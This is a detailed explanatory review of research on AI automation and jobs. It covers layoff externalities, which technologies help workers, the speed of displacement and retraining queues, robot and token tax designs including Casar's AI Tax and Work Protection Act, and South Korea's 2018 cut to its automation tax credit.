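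Prices are the weakest part of the layoff model too. In the basic version, AI does each task exactly as well as a person, so output is fixed, and firms sell all of it at whatever price buyers will pay. When spending falls, the price falls by 0.096 per unit at 48% automation and 0.06 at 30%. People who keep their incomes can then buy more, but the model misses this gain because it measures welfare as the sum of wages and profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider AI that produces more per task than a person. Firms then automate even more, as each tries to outsell the others, but goods become cheaper still, and the paper does not claim that people end up worse off overall. The model therefore leaves out much of the benefit claimed in the case for private choice.

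There is no direct evidence yet that the trap exists. The clearest sign would be falling profits in sectors that are also laying off many people, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that displacement has not reached the necessary scale. They describe their result as a weakness in the economy, not a crisis already under way. Other economists give a separate reason for gradual change, arguing that firms automate too fast because displaced workers take time to find new jobs.

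### Automating the wrong work

A firm may automate a sensible amount of work and still choose technologies that make workers poorer than they need to be. Suppose an innovation adds $10 billion to national output by raising owners' income by $20 billion and cutting workers' income by $10 billion. If the government can move $15 billion from owners to workers, each group gains $5 billion. If it can't, and it values a dollar for a worker three times as much as a dollar for an owner, it would prefer to do without the innovation.

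For this second case, Korinek and Stiglitz derive the taxes and subsidies on innovation that such a government would choose. It would favour technologies that raise demand for the work poorer people do. Navigation software, for example, lets people who don't know a city work as drivers, whereas driverless cars mostly replace them. The government would also favour progress in making goods that poorer people buy. It would be cautious about raising productivity where customers won't buy much more as the price falls, because fewer workers would then be needed.

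One counterintuitive finding is that when firms cannot easily replace labour with equipment, improving the equipment raises wages more than improving the workers does. Making every worker twice as productive is like doubling the number of workers, which lowers the value of each unit of work, while better equipment makes workers scarcer relative to the equipment they use.

The case for steering technology is strongest where social safety nets work badly. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in the current version of *Steering Technological Progress*, add that the benefits of steering grow at first as technology makes labour less valuable, but shrink beyond a certain point, after which a government does better to redistribute income directly. If AI did nearly all work, holding back technology to protect wages would make little sense.

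Firms can also gain by making workers replaceable, even when this wastes resources. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour because the employer depends on that worker's skills, but would earn $20 elsewhere. A machine that does the job for $25 an hour saves the firm $5 an hour, but the economy spends $25 to free an hour of labour worth $20. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

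Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five categories by how each affects the value of expertise, which they take to be the main source of high pay. Expertise has to be scarce as well as useful to be well paid. Air traffic controllers and school crossing guards both prevent collisions, but controllers earn about $145,000 a year and crossing guards about $40,000, because almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard in three days. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do.

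| Category | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: workers do their existing tasks faster | Electric cable stripper | Could rise or fall | About the same | Unclear |
| Capital-augmenting: existing machines improve | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Could rise or fall | About the same | Unclear |
| Automation: machines take over workers' tasks | Cable-installing robot | Falls | Falls | No |
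| New task-creating: people have new work to do | Fibre-optic cabling | Rises | Rises | Yes |
| Expertise-levelling: less expert workers take on experts' tasks | Blood oximeter | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts | Could rise or fall | Unclear |

A technology can make workers more productive without being pro-worker. If electricians strip cable twice as fast but customers want only slightly more wiring, the price of their work falls, and their pay may fall too.

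Many tools belong to more than one category. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI systems for aircraft mechanics, who earned a median of $79,000 in 2024. One uses cameras and sensors to guide an untrained person through each repair, so airlines have no reason to keep paying for trained mechanics. Another suggests tests and procedures to trained mechanics. This lets them take on harder faults, but junior mechanics who use it may compete with senior ones. A third teaches mechanics to repair spacecraft. Very few people do that job yet, so the system takes work from almost nobody, but such cases are rare.

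Acemoglu and colleagues think companies build too few pro-worker tools. Managers in conflict with a union may prefer technology that reduces their dependence on its members. Large AI developers already make money by selling automation to businesses, and start-ups tend to build what those developers will buy. Many AI researchers aim to build machines that outperform people at everything, so they are less interested in helping workers do more.

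The evidence that these incentives produce a shortage of pro-worker tools is anecdotal, as Acemoglu and colleagues concede, and such tools might simply be less profitable. One of the best examples they give came from a firm acting alone, a Chinese delivery platform whose developers built a chatbot to make phone calls for couriers with hearing impairments. It closed the gap in customer reviews between them and other couriers, and they went on to outperform the others.

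### Why it matters which tasks go

A government trying to protect workers also needs to know which of their tasks machines will take over, and that is hard to foresee. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, estimate that in 1980 inventory clerks earned $14.30 an hour and accounting clerks $13.07, adjusted for inflation. As computers spread, inventory clerks' pay fell to $12.43 by 2018, while accounting clerks' pay rose to $18.17. An official in 1980 who knew only that computers would take over routine work in both jobs would have had no reason to treat them differently.

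Autor and Thompson explain the split with two assumptions. Workers who can do a difficult task can also do easier ones, but not the reverse, and each worker has to do all the tasks that remain in the job. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter the job. The number of accounting clerks may have fallen for a simpler reason, which is that firms need only so much bookkeeping. Autor and Thompson accept this as a plausible alternative, because their model assumes that demand grows strongly as work becomes cheaper.

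These results make it harder to say which technology is pro-worker. Automation raised the value of accounting clerks' expertise, although Acemoglu and colleagues' table lists automation as a threat to expertise. It also opened more than 900,000 additional inventory jobs, some of which presumably went to people with worse alternatives. Whether that was good for workers depends on whether a government gives more weight to people who already had these jobs or to people who wanted them.

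AI could divide a single occupation in the same way. It can give senior software engineers more time for design by taking over routine coding, but junior engineers are hired for their ability to write basic code. Autor and Thompson identify another way private choices can fall short. Each firm would prefer to hire engineers who learned the job elsewhere, but if every firm stops hiring beginners, there will eventually be no experienced engineers to hire. Autor and Thompson expect apprenticeships, simulators and similar schemes to fill the gap, as medical residencies already do for doctors.

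### Can governments tell good tools from bad ones?

EIG's main objection to steering is that officials cannot know in advance what a technology will do to jobs. An AI tool can correct an employee's marketing leaflet or write one from scratch, so whether it assists or replaces the employee depends on how the firm uses it. Even if it replaces the employee, cheaper marketing might let the firm or its suppliers grow and hire more people.

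Acemoglu and colleagues describe an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their work and checks the results. They consider it potentially pro-worker, unlike the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the two tools use similar technology, and they cannot rule out that employers will eventually use the cleaning assistant the way Amazon uses its app.

The uses of a technology also change over time. Theodore Maiman, who built the first laser, called it "a solution seeking a problem" in 1964, long before lasers read barcodes or carried phone calls. EIG points out that mechanical telephone switches led to the digital switches behind modern communications, so a government that had protected telephone operators' jobs in the 1930s might have delayed far more than it intended. A tool that assists people can also become one that replaces them. In chess and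 Go, a person and a computer working together briefly outperformed either alone, but computers soon did better without the person. A subsidy for AI assistants could therefore fund early versions of tools that replace the workers they were meant to help.

Acemoglu and colleagues accept that it is hard to identify such technologies in the abstract. They would start with health care and education, where the US government already funds 43% of health spending and the public sector funds 92% of school spending. A 2009 law paid hospitals to adopt electronic health records and penalized those that didn't, and the share using them rose from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade. This shows that a government can spread a technology quickly, but not that it can choose one that makes nurses' skills more valuable.

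Industry influence could keep even capable officials from choosing well. EIG warns that large AI companies know much more about the technology than their regulators do, and could shape the rules to keep smaller competitors out. Delay also does harm, because AI is already helping with drug discovery and cancer screening.

These objections apply less directly to the layoff problem, because a tax there does not require officials to judge each tool. Officials would need to know how much spending a layoff removes, but a rough estimate might be enough. In the example, half the correct tax would recover three-quarters of the profit that firms lose by automating too much, if the government returned the revenue to them. Twice the correct tax would do as much harm as no tax. If displaced workers were moving into better-paid jobs, any tax would make things worse.

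## How much does the speed of automation matter if the end point is the same?

The layoff trap concerns how much work firms automate, but the speed of automation may matter too. Suppose AI and robots will eventually take over the same tasks whatever governments do. Displaced workers may still fare very differently if this takes five years rather than fifteen. They move to new jobs slowly, and many cannot borrow against their future earnings in the meantime. If a great many of them move at once, they also compete for the same training places and vacancies.

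### Workers who cannot wait for better pay

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, model an economy in which firms can automate some occupations but not others. Wages fall in the occupations that can be automated. Workers there can move only from time to time, may spend months unemployed or retraining when they do, and are 18% less productive afterwards because some of their skills no longer apply. Their income therefore drops and later partly recovers. Most people in that position would like to borrow, but the model does not allow it. This assumption is harsher than reality, though there is evidence that people who lose their jobs often cannot borrow enough to keep up their spending.

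Suppose such a worker can spend $30,000 a year while displaced and $45,000 a year later on. In Beraja and Zorzi's main calibration, doubling a person's spending halves the value of an extra dollar, so a dollar during displacement is worth as much to this worker as $1.50 afterwards. A firm that can borrow at 2% treats a dollar today as worth only about $1.02 next year. It therefore automates at the pace that suits its owners, ignoring that the worker loses wages when they have the least to spend. If slower automation cost the owners $1.20 later for every dollar of wages it preserved now, the worker would gain more than the owners lost.

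Beraja and Zorzi fit a fuller version of the model to the United States since 1980, when 56% of workers had routine jobs. The best policy in the model is a temporary tax on investment in automation, which starts at about 5%, rises to 6.5% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years instead of 16 to get halfway to its final level. Workers in the automated occupations gain the equivalent of a permanent 0.80% rise in consumption. Workers in other occupations lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%, which leaves an overall gain of 0.20%.

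That is a small gain, and an earlier version of the paper by Beraja and Zorzi (2022) put it at 4%, so its size depends on modelling choices. The published estimate is fairly stable, ranging from 0.19% to 0.29% under the alternatives they tried. But it describes a slow historical episode, and Beraja and Zorzi report a larger gain when wages in the two groups of occupations diverge faster than they did after 1980, as they might with AI.

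Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, reach a similar policy for a different reason. They assume that a dollar does more good for a worker whose pay has fallen than for one whose pay has risen, while Beraja and Zorzi deliberately leave out any preference for helping the losers. Lehr and Restrepo divide the economy into "islands", each representing a kind of job. A new technology arrives on some islands and gets cheaper over time, which lowers wages there and raises them elsewhere. Workers leave the disrupted islands at a constant rate.

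Lehr and Restrepo's model is matched to the experience of Americans who held routine jobs in 1985, whose wages grew 16% less by 2007 than those of similar workers in other jobs. To fit this, only 2.7% of disrupted workers can move to other kinds of work each year. At that rate half would still be in the same kind of work after about 26 years, though retirement and new entrants speed up the change. Lehr and Restrepo find that the best policy would have been a tax of 7.5–10% on automation for the first decade, followed by a gradual phase-out. Disrupted workers lose the equivalent of 1–3% of their consumption without the tax, but lose nothing and may gain up to 1% with it.

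They also apply the model to Colombia, which cut its effective tariffs by 37.5% over two years from 1990. About 3% of workers in the protected industries moved to other work each year, and the best policy would have kept a quarter of the original tariffs in place after ten years. The rapid cut would have been justified only if about 20% of workers had moved each year. The case for gradual change therefore depends heavily on how quickly people can move.

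Lehr and Restrepo's result implies that taxing the use of machines is better than holding back research. Suppose a person does a job for $100. With a 5% tax on machines, a machine that does the job for $98 would cost the firm $102.90, so the firm keeps the person and the economy loses $2. A firm whose machine does the job for $60 still buys it and pays $3 in tax, which the government can hand back to households. If the technology had improved more slowly, so that the machine cost $63, workers who compete with it would be equally protected, but nobody would receive the $3. Lehr and Restrepo find no gain from slower progress in automation even where no tax exists, and in a 2023 version of the paper they estimated that progress at half the speed would have cut welfare by 0.2%.

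Beraja and Zorzi, like Lehr and Restrepo, regard a tax on automation as second best. If officials could identify displaced workers and pay them directly, there would be no reason to slow automation. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that matching the benefit of their tax with wage supplements would cost about $19,000 per automated worker, or roughly $1.1 trillion in total. By comparison, the US programme that helps workers displaced by trade had a budget of $551 million in 2022. Slowing automation also gives workers less reason to leave the affected jobs, and direct payments might do the same. Where this effect is strong, Lehr and Restrepo would remove the tax sooner.

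### A queue for new jobs

In both of these models, a worker's chance of moving on does not fall when more people are trying to move. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, drops that assumption. The model starts with the S-shaped curve that describes how many technologies spread. If a is the share of eventual adoption that has already happened, it grows at the rate

da/dt = κa(1 − a)

where κ sets the speed. Adoption is slow at first because few firms have the technology, fastest at the halfway point, and slow again when few firms are left to adopt it. Going from 10% to 90% takes 2 × ln(9)/κ years, or about 4.4/κ. Levy Yeyati compares a slow path, with κ at 0.3, and a fast one, with κ at 1.

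On both paths AI eventually takes over 35% of all work. The share of the workforce newly displaced each year is 0.35 × κa(1 − a), which peaks at 0.35 × κ/4 when a is one half.

| | Slow path | Fast path |
|---|---|---|
| Years from 10% to 90% adoption | 14.6 | 4.4 |
| Year of peak displacement | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| Peak displacement per year, share of workforce | 2.625% | 8.75% |
| Total displaced from the start, share of workforce | 31.5% | 31.5% |
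| Share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good | 8% | 26% |
| The same people as a share of the workforce | 2.5% | 8.2% |

In a country with 100 million workers, the fast path would push about 8.2 million people out of work permanently, compared with 2.5 million on the slow path, even though the same number lose their jobs in both cases.

The difference comes from limited adjustment capacity. Levy Yeyati sets the number of people who settle into new work in a year at

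Z(1 − e^(−1.26U/Z))

where U is the number of people in the queue and Z is the capacity. The 1.26 comes from US training records and means that a person takes about nine and a half months on average when there is no crowding. Levy Yeyati's central case sets Z at 2.625% of the workforce a year, equal to the slow path's peak.

If 2% of the workforce is in the queue, the formula implies that the system successfully places 1.6% of the workforce a year, with a typical wait of about 15 months. If 10% is in the queue, it places only 2.6% a year and the typical wait is nearly four years. On the fast path, adoption goes from 10% to 90% in 4.4 years. Firms displace 28% of the workforce in that time, but the system can place at most 11.5%, so at least 16% must be still waiting or no longer looking.

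People in the queue can leave it for an alternative such as disability benefits or early retirement. In the model, chances to leave come at random, about once every three and a half years, and a worker takes one if leaving is worth more than staying. A longer queue makes staying less attractive because it delays the next wage. Large groups of newly retrained workers also enter the same occupations together, which lowers the wage they were waiting for.

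Levy Yeyati adjusted the model so that its slow path would match the 8% in the table, which comes from a January 2024 survey of displaced Americans. It is the share who had been in paid work or on unemployment benefit since losing their job but had later left the labour force. The share ranged from 4% of those under 35 to 18% of those aged 55 to 67. To set how strongly workers respond to worse prospects, Levy Yeyati used evidence that long-term unemployed people had a 9.3% chance of giving up the job search in a given month, and that ten extra weeks of unemployment benefit lowered that chance by about half a percentage point. Only the 26% is a result of the model, and it extrapolates from behaviour in ordinary times to a much more crowded labour market.

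### When the fast path pays for itself

The fast path brings the productivity gain forward, which is worth about four and a half extra years of the full gain at Levy Yeyati's 4% discount rate. But workers lose earnings because more of them leave the workforce for good and the rest wait longer for work. These losses come to about 54% of one year's national output. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a break-even gain of 12%, so the fast path yields more output than the slow one only if automation eventually makes the economy more than 12% more productive than it was at the start.

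About 8.1 of the 12 points come from people leaving work and 3.8 from waiting. The welfare calculation gives a lower break-even gain because it counts the value of the time that people who stop working have for family, housework or rest. Levy Yeyati uses an experiment with job applicants to value that time at 58% of lost earnings. That leaves 42% of the cost of leaving, or about 3.4 points, and adding the 3.8 for waiting gives a break-even gain of 7.2%.

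Levy Yeyati compares these thresholds with three outside estimates of the gain from AI. One, based on the working hours people report saving, is 1.4%. The other two, from the OECD, are 4.07% and 9.37% over ten years. In the central case, only the 9.37% gain would justify the fast path on welfare grounds, and none of the three would justify it on output grounds.

### Slower adoption or more capacity

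A government can shorten the queue by slowing arrivals or adding places. Levy Yeyati recalculates the break-even gain for a range of capacities.

| Capacity, share of workforce a year | Break-even gain in welfare | Break-even gain in output |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 2.63% | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.31% | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.66% | 8.1% | 14.5% |
| 0.44% | 7.6% | 13.6% |

Doubling capacity from the central case cuts the welfare threshold by more than half, so even the OECD's lower estimate would then justify the fast path. In a February 2026 version of the paper, Levy Yeyati argues that the two remedies work together, since an economy that can place more people should allow faster adoption. The usual instinct to protect workers by slowing technology would then be a poor substitute for building capacity first.

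The break-even gain falls again in the bottom rows because the slow path is already bad there. When capacity is 1.31%, 24% of displaced workers leave for good even on the slow path, and 45% on the fast one. With even fewer retraining places, so many leave on the slow path that going faster adds less harm. A low break-even gain can therefore mean either that a country copes well or that it copes badly at any speed. Because the figure measures only the extra harm from going faster, a government that looked at nothing else could wrongly conclude that a weak retraining system was a reason not to worry about speed.

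Training capacity also has to expand early. If it grows by 5% a year, the welfare threshold falls only from 7.2% to 6.5%, because after 4.4 years there would be only about a quarter more places. Most of the expansion therefore has to come before the peak, when few people have lost their jobs and the spending is hardest to justify. Whether retraining programmes work well enough to deserve that money is a separate question.

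Firms have little reason of their own to delay automation. Levy Yeyati estimates that at the peak of the slow path, displacing one more worker costs society about 2.5 years of average earnings. The displaced worker bears 1.22 years and the other people in the queue bear 1.29. An employer that fully compensated the displaced worker would still ignore the cost to the others. If the same job were cut five years later, that cost would be only 0.46 years, mostly because the queue would be shorter. Discounting explains a small part of the drop.

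The risk is probably greater for virtual automation, because a 4.4-year transition is conceivable for office work, while factories and warehouses would be closer to the slow path. If the two waves come at different times, the people they displace will not all need new jobs at once, and office workers may find in-person work before the second wave arrives. The gap between the waves would stop helping if robots became cheap while many displaced office workers were still looking for jobs.

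### How far to trust the figures

Capacity is the weakest number in the model because nobody has measured it. Levy Yeyati treats it as a scenario and assumes the shape of the formula that limits how many people can move in a year. The main US federal training scheme served only 37,119 displaced workers in the year to mid-2025, but most routes back to work, including simply finding a new job, do not go through it. Some countries may be able to place far more than 2.6% of their workforce a year. The estimate of how long a move takes without a queue is based on people who chose to enter a training scheme and found jobs afterwards, so it may be too short for everyone else. The model also assumes that everyone who stays in the queue eventually succeeds in moving.

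Levy Yeyati's model covers only part of the economy and leaves out two effects that work in opposite directions. In it, the jobs that take in displaced workers gain nothing from automation elsewhere, so their wages fall as people arrive. If cheaper software raised demand for builders or nurses, wages there might hold up and fewer people would leave. Layoffs could also reduce spending across the economy, as in the layoff trap, which would make those jobs scarcer.

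The model takes its productivity gains from other studies and does not connect them to the amount of work that AI takes over. The threshold rises from 3.8% if AI eventually takes over 25% of work to 9.9% if it takes over 45%, but a technology that replaces more people should also produce a larger gain. If the OECD estimates are scaled in proportion, the upper one still passes the welfare test in both cases and the lower one still fails.

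The other important assumption is the value of time outside work. If that time is worth 30% of lost earnings, the welfare threshold rises to 9.5%, just above the OECD's upper estimate, which can reverse the conclusion. Levy Yeyati also counts the same number of future working years however long a person has waited, which overstates the loss for some older workers. Most of the other changes Levy Yeyati tried leave the threshold between 7% and 8%, which supports the mechanism but cannot make up for the missing data on capacity.

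### What delay costs

Slowing adoption delays all the benefits of automation. The slow path gives up about four and a half years of the full gain.

| Productivity gain at full adoption | Output lost to delay, share of one year's output | Harm avoided (welfare measure), share of one year's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 6% | 32% |
| 4.07% | 18% | 32% |
| 9.37% | 42% | 32% |

Delay is clearly worth it in the first two cases but not in the third. These figures assume that the final gain is the same at any speed. If firms learn by using AI, or if AI speeds up research, going slower would also reduce the gain in later years. Lehr and Restrepo leave out such learning and say that their tax should come on top of any subsidy that learning justifies, so the two could partly cancel out. Beraja and Zorzi likewise suggest that a government might only need to temporarily reduce existing automation subsidies.

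Delaying automation lowers incomes mostly for people the delay does not protect. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, these are workers in other occupations and people not yet in the workforce, who receive lower wages or dividends. Each loses little, but there are many of them, and they did nothing to cause the problem.

None of the three models includes the value of better health, which could be the largest loss from a general slowdown. A hypothetical cancer-screening tool might prevent 1,000 deaths a year once every hospital used it. If it spread along Levy Yeyati's slow path instead of the fast one, it would prevent about 5,400 fewer deaths in total. But a tool like that may displace very few workers, so slowing it would do little to shorten the queue. Software that replaces claims clerks displaces many more people, and its main benefit is lower costs, so postponing it for a few years would probably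 do much less harm.

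## Can taxes and subsidies steer automation?

A government that wanted to delay claims software but not cancer screening would have to raise the price of one without raising the price of the other. The usual proposal is an automation tax, meaning any tax that raises the cost of replacing a worker with a machine. Examples include robot taxes and token taxes, which apply to the units of text or data that an AI model processes. Existing taxes already influence whether employers replace workers with machines, because the United States and most European countries tax wages more heavily than equipment.

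### What a worker and a machine cost in tax

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that taxes took between 25.5% and 33.5% of US labour costs, but only about 5% of the return on equipment and software after the 2017 tax law. They concluded that this difference leads US firms to automate too much.

Suppose an insurer pays a claims clerk $50,000 a year. The insurer and the clerk each owe about $3,800 in payroll taxes, and a single clerk without children owes roughly another $3,800 in federal income tax. Before any state taxes, the government collects about $11,500 of the $53,800 that the job costs the insurer, or 21%, and the clerk takes home about $42,300. If software can do the work for $48,000 a year, the insurer saves $5,800 by switching. But if the clerk's time elsewhere is worth no more than $42,300, the economy has spent $48,000 to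 free labour worth less than that.

The insurer deducts both the salary and the software bill from its taxable profit, so the corporate income tax favours neither. The gap comes from payroll and income taxes. It is somewhat smaller than 21% because part of the software bill pays the supplier's staff, who owe tax too.

Unlike a software subscription, a robot lasts for years, so a firm would normally spread the tax deduction for it over its life. US law currently lets firms deduct the full price at once. On a $100,000 robot, at the federal corporate rate of 21%, that saves $21,000 in tax in the first year. Spread evenly over ten years, the same savings would be worth about $17,000 today at a 5% discount rate, so the rule cuts the cost of the robot by about 4%. Ending it would make robots more expensive but would barely affect an office that rents its software by the month.

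It is less clear whether this gap has caused much automation. *Automation and Taxation* (2021) found no evidence that changes in the tax system had driven excessive automation in Europe.

### When economists would tax a machine

The standard advice in public finance is to tax what people earn or spend, not the equipment firms use, because a tax on equipment makes firms produce less from the same resources. The case for a robot tax depends on the income tax being unable to separate workers who lose from automation from those who gain. Two people who each earn $50,000 pay the same income tax, even if robots are lowering one's wages and raising the other's.

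Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, model routine workers who chose their occupation before robots became cheap and can no longer leave it. A robot tax supports their wages while they are working. Younger people choose an occupation knowing that robots exist, so supporting routine wages for them would only draw more of them into routine jobs. The best tax therefore falls to zero once the current routine workers have retired.

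Costinot and Werning (2023), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, use estimates of how much robots change wages at different income levels to calculate a tax of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. The tax can shrink as automation spreads, even if inequality is growing, because it depends on how much one more robot changes relative wages. Thuemmel (2023), in *Optimal Taxation of Robots*, finds that a robot tax narrows the wage gap between routine workers and better-paid professionals but can widen the gap between routine workers and low-paid manual workers. A subsidy can therefore be better while robots are rare. A tax becomes worthwhile as they spread, though both the tax and its benefit become very small once robots are cheap.

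In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) model an economy with office workers, manual workers, ordinary machines and AI. In their model, more machinery raises office wages relative to manual wages, while more AI lowers them. As long as office workers are better off, AI narrows the gap, so the best policy is to subsidise AI and tax ordinary machinery. Once AI has pushed office wages down far enough, the best policy is to tax AI and subsidise manual work and machinery, even with a basic income.

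Growiec and colleagues describe the turning point as the moment when office workers start to consider manual jobs. In their model, however, workers cannot change type, and the policy reverses when manual workers become the group that pays for redistribution and might work less to avoid it. A government looking for the turning point should therefore watch relative pay as well as job changes. The model does not specify how large the tax should be or when it should start.

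| Model | Best policy | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles | Robot tax | Until current routine workers retire |
| Costinot and Werning | Robot tax of 1% to 3.7% | No fixed date, but can shrink as robots spread |
| Thuemmel | Subsidy, then a small robot tax | Fades as robots become cheap |
| Lehr and Restrepo | Automation tax of 7.5% to 10% | Full rate for a decade, then phased out |
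| Beraja and Zorzi | Automation tax peaking at 6.5% | Roughly zero by year 25 |
| Growiec and colleagues | AI subsidy, then an AI tax | No end date |

The results differ largely because the taxes are meant to protect different people. Costinot and Werning's tax is small because it is based on the measured effects of robots on the wage distribution, which were modest. Lehr and Restrepo's is larger because it protects one group whose wages fell 16% behind and who could rarely move to other work. The tax lasts a working life if affected workers leave their jobs only by retiring, but it can end sooner if they gradually move to other work.

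Instead of taxing the technology, Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, would tax workers whose wages AI raises, such as the engineers who build it, and give the money to the workers it replaces. The tax rate needed to keep the replaced workers at their old standard of living rises at first and later falls, because the winners' incomes grow enough to fund the same compensation at a lower rate. Jackson and Kanik assume that people work the same hours whatever the tax, so taxing wages does not reduce output in their model. The argument for taxing machines becomes stronger if high earners respond by working less or moving abroad.

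### Counting robots and tokens

To levy any of these taxes, a government needs a unit it can count. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the policy institute American Action Forum, asks what counts as one robot and how anyone would identify one token.

The International Federation of Robotics defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable machine arm that moves along at least three axes. A tax that used this definition would not cover driverless taxis or the wheeled platforms that carry shelves around Amazon's warehouses. The Japanese economy ministry's broader definition, based on sensing, deciding and acting, would include the taxis but might also cover a modern lift. Firms would have a reason to buy machines that fell just outside whichever definition the tax used.

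A flat charge per machine would also be proportionally higher for cheaper machines. Industrial robots cost between $20,000 and $400,000, so a $2,000 levy would add 10% to the price of the cheapest and 0.5% to that of the most expensive. South Korea's tax credit avoids both problems by paying a percentage of the price of equipment on an official list. Such a list is easier to use for a credit than for a tax, because a firm claiming a credit wants to prove its machine is on it.

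Tokens look simpler to tax because AI companies already count them to bill their largest customers, as an opinion article in The American Prospect points out. But a fixed charge per token would soon be out of date as prices fall. If a million tokens cost $2, a charge of 10 cents per million adds 5%. If the price then fell thirteenfold in a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates, the same tokens would cost about 15 cents and the charge would add 65%.

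Tom Steyer, a Democratic candidate for governor of California in 2026, proposed a tax of "a fraction of a cent" on every unit of data that large AI companies process. If a unit meant one token, a tax of even a hundredth of a cent would add $100 to the cost of a million tokens, which usually sell for far less than that. A tax set as a percentage of the price would avoid this problem, but it would raise less per token as prices fall.

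Token counts also differ between models, because developers divide text into tokens in different ways and a model that reasons at length may produce thousands of them before giving a one-line answer. The number of tokens also does not show whether anyone lost work. A nurse who uses AI to draft notes may use as many as an insurer that has replaced a clerk.

Software is harder to tax by location than robots are. An inspector can find a robot in a building, although a firm can put the building in another country. An insurer in Ohio can send its claims to a data centre abroad without moving anyone. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes assigning the right to tax partly by where customers use the AI and where the revenue arises, much as countries already tax imported digital services. That would not reach a firm that downloads an open-weight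 model, one whose developer has published the files needed to run it, and uses it on its own computers, because there is no sale to tax.

### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the most detailed American proposal, H.R. 10044, on August 6, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees. It would tax companies that develop large AI models, sell access to them or modify them. Each would owe whichever of two amounts is higher:

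tax = the larger of 2% × V and 3% × R

V is the market value of the tokens a company processes, and R is its revenue from AI services, including certain dealings with affiliated companies. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that these rates apply when unemployment is 5% or less, and rise when it is higher. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the bill uses the U-4 measure of unemployment, which adds to the usual count people who have given up looking because they believe there is no work for them. Some research and non-profit uses would be exempt, and the Treasury could suspend the tax in a national emergency.

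In an interview quoted by TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*, Casar explained that the double calculation means a company that redefined a token to lower its bill would still owe tax on revenue. At these rates, the token calculation affects the bill only if V is more than one and a half times R. A developer with $10 billion of revenue would owe $300 million unless its tokens were worth more than $15 billion, which could happen if it gave a lot of AI away for free.

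According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Casar's office, 2026), a company that uses an open-weight model would pay the tax only if it uses the model to cut workforce costs. Someone would have to prove why a firm adopted a model. The rule would also treat similar firms differently. A hospital that bought an AI note-taker from a taxed developer might pay more for it, while one that ran an open-weight model for the same purpose would owe nothing if it wasn't trying to cut workforce costs.

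The starting rates are too low to change many decisions. If the software supplier passed on the full 3% tax, the insurer's bill would rise by $1,440 a year, but it would still save more than $4,300 by replacing the clerk. The tax would have to reach about 12% to remove the saving. At Epoch AI's rate of price decline, developers could offset a 3% tax in about four days. Casar's office says the tax would help cancel the tax break for replacing workers, but these rates would cancel only a small part of it.

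The revenue would go to a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration, which would pay states, cities, tribes, schools and charities to hire people. The jobs would be in 17 areas, including child care, housing and infrastructure, and would have to offer at least 30 hours a week, health cover and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to a fifth of the money could fund existing training programmes, but Casar argues that training alone would not be enough. Hiring people directly would shorten the queue for new jobs that Levy Yeyati describes, but only by as many people as the tax could pay to hire. If taxable AI revenue were $100 billion and each job cost $75,000 a year, the 3% rate would pay for about 40,000 jobs.

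Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, argues that if AI does not replace many workers, the tax will raise little, and if it does, the money will be needed. This is true of the rising rates but less so of the revenue, because AI companies could earn a great deal from tools that replace nobody. Unemployment also rises in ordinary recessions, when the rate would go up for reasons unrelated to AI.

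Critics also object to taxing revenue instead of profit. The Tax Foundation, a research group that generally favours lower taxes, notes in its review of proposed data-centre taxes that a tax on gross receipts allows no deduction for costs and accumulates along a supply chain. The revenue half of Casar's tax has a similar weakness. If companies could not raise their prices, a 3% tax on revenue would take 30% of the profit of a company that resells AI at a 10% profit margin, but 5% of the profit of one with a 60% margin.

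### What happened when South Korea cut its credit

South Korea is the closest thing to a test of a robot tax. From 2002 it gave firms a tax credit for buying automated equipment, on top of normal depreciation. In 2018 a new government cut the rate from 5% to 3% for medium-sized firms and from 3% to 1% for large ones, but left it at 7% for small ones. Reporters called this the world's first robot tax, although it only reduced a subsidy. The cut is more useful as an experiment because the government made it to narrow the gap between large and small companies, not in response to automation.

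*Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (Braun, 2026) includes a study, written with four co-authors, that compared robot installations by industry in South Korea and Japan before and after the cut in the credit. Korean industries installed 28% fewer robots relative to their Japanese counterparts. Within South Korea, installations also fell more in industries where a larger share of firms lost part of the credit. Company accounts do not show spending on robots, so the researchers measured all investment in fixed assets. As a share of total assets, this investment fell by about three percentage points at affected firms relative to unaffected ones.

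A 28% fall is a surprisingly strong response to such a small change. For a large firm, losing two points of credit raised the cost of a $100 robot from $97 to $99, or about 2%. Either robot purchases are very sensitive to price, or something else contributed. Installations began to fall in 2017, after the government announced the cut but before it took effect, when firms should have been buying early to get the larger credit. In 2018 the government also raised the corporate tax rate on the largest companies. The researchers could remove those companies from the firm-level data but not from the industry figures.

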